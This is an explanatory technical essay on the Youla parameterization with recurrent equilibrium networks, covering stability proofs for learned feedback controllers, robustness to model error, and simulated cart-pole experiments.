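A stable controller can destabilize a stable plant, so building the controller from a REN is not enough. The Youla parameterization, which control theorists developed for linear controllers in the 1970s, removes this obstacle by changing the controller's input. Take a linear plant whose state is not fully measured,

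x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + d₁(k),  y(k) = C x(k) + d₂(k),

where d₁ and d₂ are disturbances and measurement noise. A conventional linear controller uses an observer, which runs a model of the plant and corrects its state estimate x̂ with the prediction error e:

e(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k),  x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L e(k).

The conventional command is −Kx̂, with K and L chosen so that A − BK and A − LC are stable. Now add the output r of any stable system Q that takes e as its input:

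u(k) = −K x̂(k) + r(k),  r = Q(e).

Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's gives the estimation error z = x − x̂:

z(k+1) = (A − LC) z(k) + d₁(k) − L d₂(k),  e(k) = C z(k) + d₂(k).

The command cancels out of e because it affects the plant and the model equally, so Q cannot influence its own input. The disturbances drive e, e drives r, and r drives the stable linear loop, which leaves no feedback path through Q that could become unstable. If Q is contracting and has a finite Lipschitz constant, the whole loop has both properties too.

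*Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (Wang, Barbara and colleagues, 2021) also proves the converse. If another controller makes the loop contracting with a finite Lipschitz constant, the Youla form can reproduce it with a Q that contains that controller and a copy of the observer. This Q reconstructs the measurement as Cx̂ + e and outputs the controller's command minus the conventional one. The controller and observer inside Q behave like the real loop with particular disturbances, so Q is contracting too. The Youla form therefore covers exactly these controllers.

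In a Youla-REN, Q is a REN, so gradient descent can change its free parameters without making the loop unstable. Wang and Manchester (2021) introduced this combination in *Youla-REN*. Wang, Barbara and colleagues prove that, for bounded inputs, a REN with enough states and neurons can approximate any contracting Q with a finite Lipschitz constant as closely as desired.

A nonlinear Q can be useful even when the plant is linear. Revay and colleagues give an example in which the command must stay between −5 and 5. A linear controller that respects this limit for large disturbances must also respond weakly to small ones, whereas a nonlinear Q can respond strongly to small disturbances and limit its response to large ones. Revay and colleagues randomly generated a REN with 500 neurons and trained only its output weights, which made the design problem convex.

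### What a wrong model does

The cancellation requires the observer's model to match the plant. Take the plant x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k) + d(k) with the state measured exactly. The conventional command is −0.6x(k), and the prediction error is

e(k) = x(k) − 1.1x(k−1) − u(k−1) = d(k−1).

With r = 100e, the controller amplifies disturbances a hundredfold, but the loop is stable. If the plant's true factor is 1.11 instead of 1.1, the prediction error gains a term 0.01x(k−1), which closes a feedback path through Q. The state then grows by about 29% at each step.

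Limiting Q's gain restores a margin for such errors. If the true factor is a constant between 1.0 and 1.2, the gain from r to e is at most 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable for every Q with a Lipschitz constant below 4.

This limit is much less restrictive than the one for a residual controller u = −0.6x + r(x), in which the learned part takes the state as its input. There the gain from r to x is up to 2.5, so the Lipschitz constant of r must be below 0.4. The controller u = −1.1x, for example, removes a disturbance in a single step when the model is exact. Its residual form has r = −0.5x, which exceeds the limit, while its Youla form has r = −0.5e, which is well within the Youla limit, provided that the controller treats a nonzero starting state as the first prediction error. The small-gain test is less conservative for the Youla form because a good model leaves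 only a weak path from r back to e.

The guarantee is global, so it also fails for an unstable plant if the command has a hard limit. In their experiment with a command limit, Wang, Barbara and colleagues penalized commands that exceeded it but did not clip them.

### Nonlinear plants

If the whole state is measured and the model is exact, the argument also applies to nonlinear plants x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + d(k). The controller can still compute the previous disturbance exactly, as x(k) − f(x(k−1), u(k−1)), and Q cannot influence it. Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Neural System Level Synthesis*, developed this idea from system level synthesis, a method that designs the closed loop's responses to disturbances directly. They combine a base controller with a freely chosen stable system, which they also build from RENs, and show that this construction gives every stabilizing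 controller for a given nonlinear plant and no others. A follow-up by the same group, *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (2024), treats plants that are already stable.

*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares neural system level synthesis with Youla-REN. Neural system level synthesis requires the full state and guarantees only a finite gain, which does not imply that two runs of the loop converge to each other. Youla-REN can work from partial measurements and can guarantee such convergence, but for a nonlinear plant it cannot always do both at once.

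Their counterexample has a single state:

x(k+1) = 0.5|x(k)| + u(k) + d(k).

The observer is a copy of the plant without the disturbance, and Q computes min(2.5 − 5e, 0) from the prediction error e = x − x̂. Each part is stable by itself, but the absolute value prevents the command from cancelling in the error equation, so Q influences its own input. With a constant disturbance of 2, a run starting from x = 0 and x̂ = −1 settles at about −1.44, while one starting from x = −1 and x̂ = 0 eventually cycles through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3. The state is measured exactly, but this observer does not use the measurement to correct its estimate. Predicting each state from the previous measured state would avoid the problem.

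The states stay bounded because the plant and its copy are both contracting, which limits e however large the command is. For general nonlinear plants with partial measurements, Barbara and colleagues prove that if the disturbances are bounded, any two runs with the same inputs end up within a distance proportional to the largest disturbance. Without disturbances, the two runs converge. The theorem requires a base controller that already makes the loop contracting, and a contracting observer that reproduces the plant exactly when there are no disturbances. For a complicated machine, finding such an observer may be harder than training Q.

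### Experiments with Youla-REN

Wang, Barbara and colleagues compared controllers on a linearised cart-pole, using ten random seeds for each. Youla-REN reached the lowest cost in the fewest training rounds. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, reached a similar cost in the Youla form but learned more slowly and had no stability guarantee. Every type of network did better with the prediction error as input than with the raw measurements. With 140 neurons, a training round took 0.18 seconds for Youla-REN, versus 36.76 seconds for the projection method of Gu and colleagues. Youla-REN also worked with random search, which perturbs the parameters and measures the cost without computing gradients. Each perturbed controller is stable, so in principle the search could run on a real machine.

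Barbara and colleagues tested harder tasks in 2025. In one, the cost penalised only the size of the command, so a controller that did nothing would have had the lowest cost and let the plant diverge. Youla-REN reduced the cost while keeping the loop stable. Another task used a linear plant whose optimal controller has almost no stability margin. Residual RENs, which received the raw measurements, sometimes seemed stable in the 100-second training runs but diverged in longer tests. Youla-REN came close to the optimal cost and stayed stable. However, the simulated plant matched the observer's model exactly, and a controller so close to an optimum with almost no margin would probably tolerate little model error.

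The third task included model error. The observer assumed that a cart-pole's pole had a mass of 0.2 kg, but the actual mass ranged from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. Barbara and colleagues limited Q's gain with the small-gain theorem and added a filter that allows more gain at frequencies where the prediction error is less sensitive to Q. Youla-REN was stable over the whole range of masses and performed about as well as a time-invariant linear controller designed with the true mass. A residual LSTM without a stability guarantee did well for most masses but became unstable for light poles. LSTMs without a base controller sometimes performed similarly, but only after many more training rounds, and the best one was unstable in long tests.

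The network's nonlinearity and its input both affected performance. A linear Q with the same guarantee levelled off at a higher cost, and a residual REN with a small-gain guarantee did much worse. Adjusted for the different scales of their filters, the small-gain limit allowed the Youla version about 230 times as much gain as the residual version.

These comparisons do not separate the benefit of the guarantee from the benefit of knowing the plant. The observer supplies a model that an LSTM without an observer has to learn from experience, and the residual networks receive no prediction errors. The proof for Youla-REN requires this information, so the comparison is fair for an engineer who has a good model, but it provides little evidence about tasks where no such model exists.

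### Faster networks and real machines

A REN's neurons must be computed in sequence, which makes poor use of a GPU's parallel hardware. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) therefore sets D to zero and replaces the activation functions with a deep network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, such as a chain of sandwich layers. A formula for the linear part keeps its gain from w to v below 1, so the combination is contracting by the small-gain theorem. The small-gain condition is less restrictive here than for a fixed plant, because training adjusts both parts and can learn any rescaling that would help satisfy it.

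On a control task, the new network took 16.8 microseconds per time step on a GPU, compared with 767 for a REN of similar size, and performed similarly. Across five tasks it was 14.5 to 45.7 times faster, with slightly worse accuracy on two of them. A controller that runs 50 times a second has 20,000 microseconds per step, so on this hardware the speedup matters mainly for training, which simulates many long runs. Reducing the number of internal states also saves computation, and *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) shows how to do this while keeping the guarantees.

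The control experiments described here all took place in simulation, and in 2024 Barbara and colleagues left open whether the robustness of Lipschitz-bounded policies would carry over to real robots. They cite two uses of RENs that are closer to hardware: a 2025 controller for inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current, and a charge estimator for flow batteries. They also cite work from 2025 and 2026 on state-space networks with built-in gain bounds, which could serve as controllers but have not yet been tested at scale.

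On a real machine, the designer would need a reliable upper bound on the gain from the added command to the prediction error, because that bound determines how large Q's Lipschitz constant can be. Barbara and colleagues say that learning in real time with stability guarantees requires tight estimates of this gain for complex systems such as robots.
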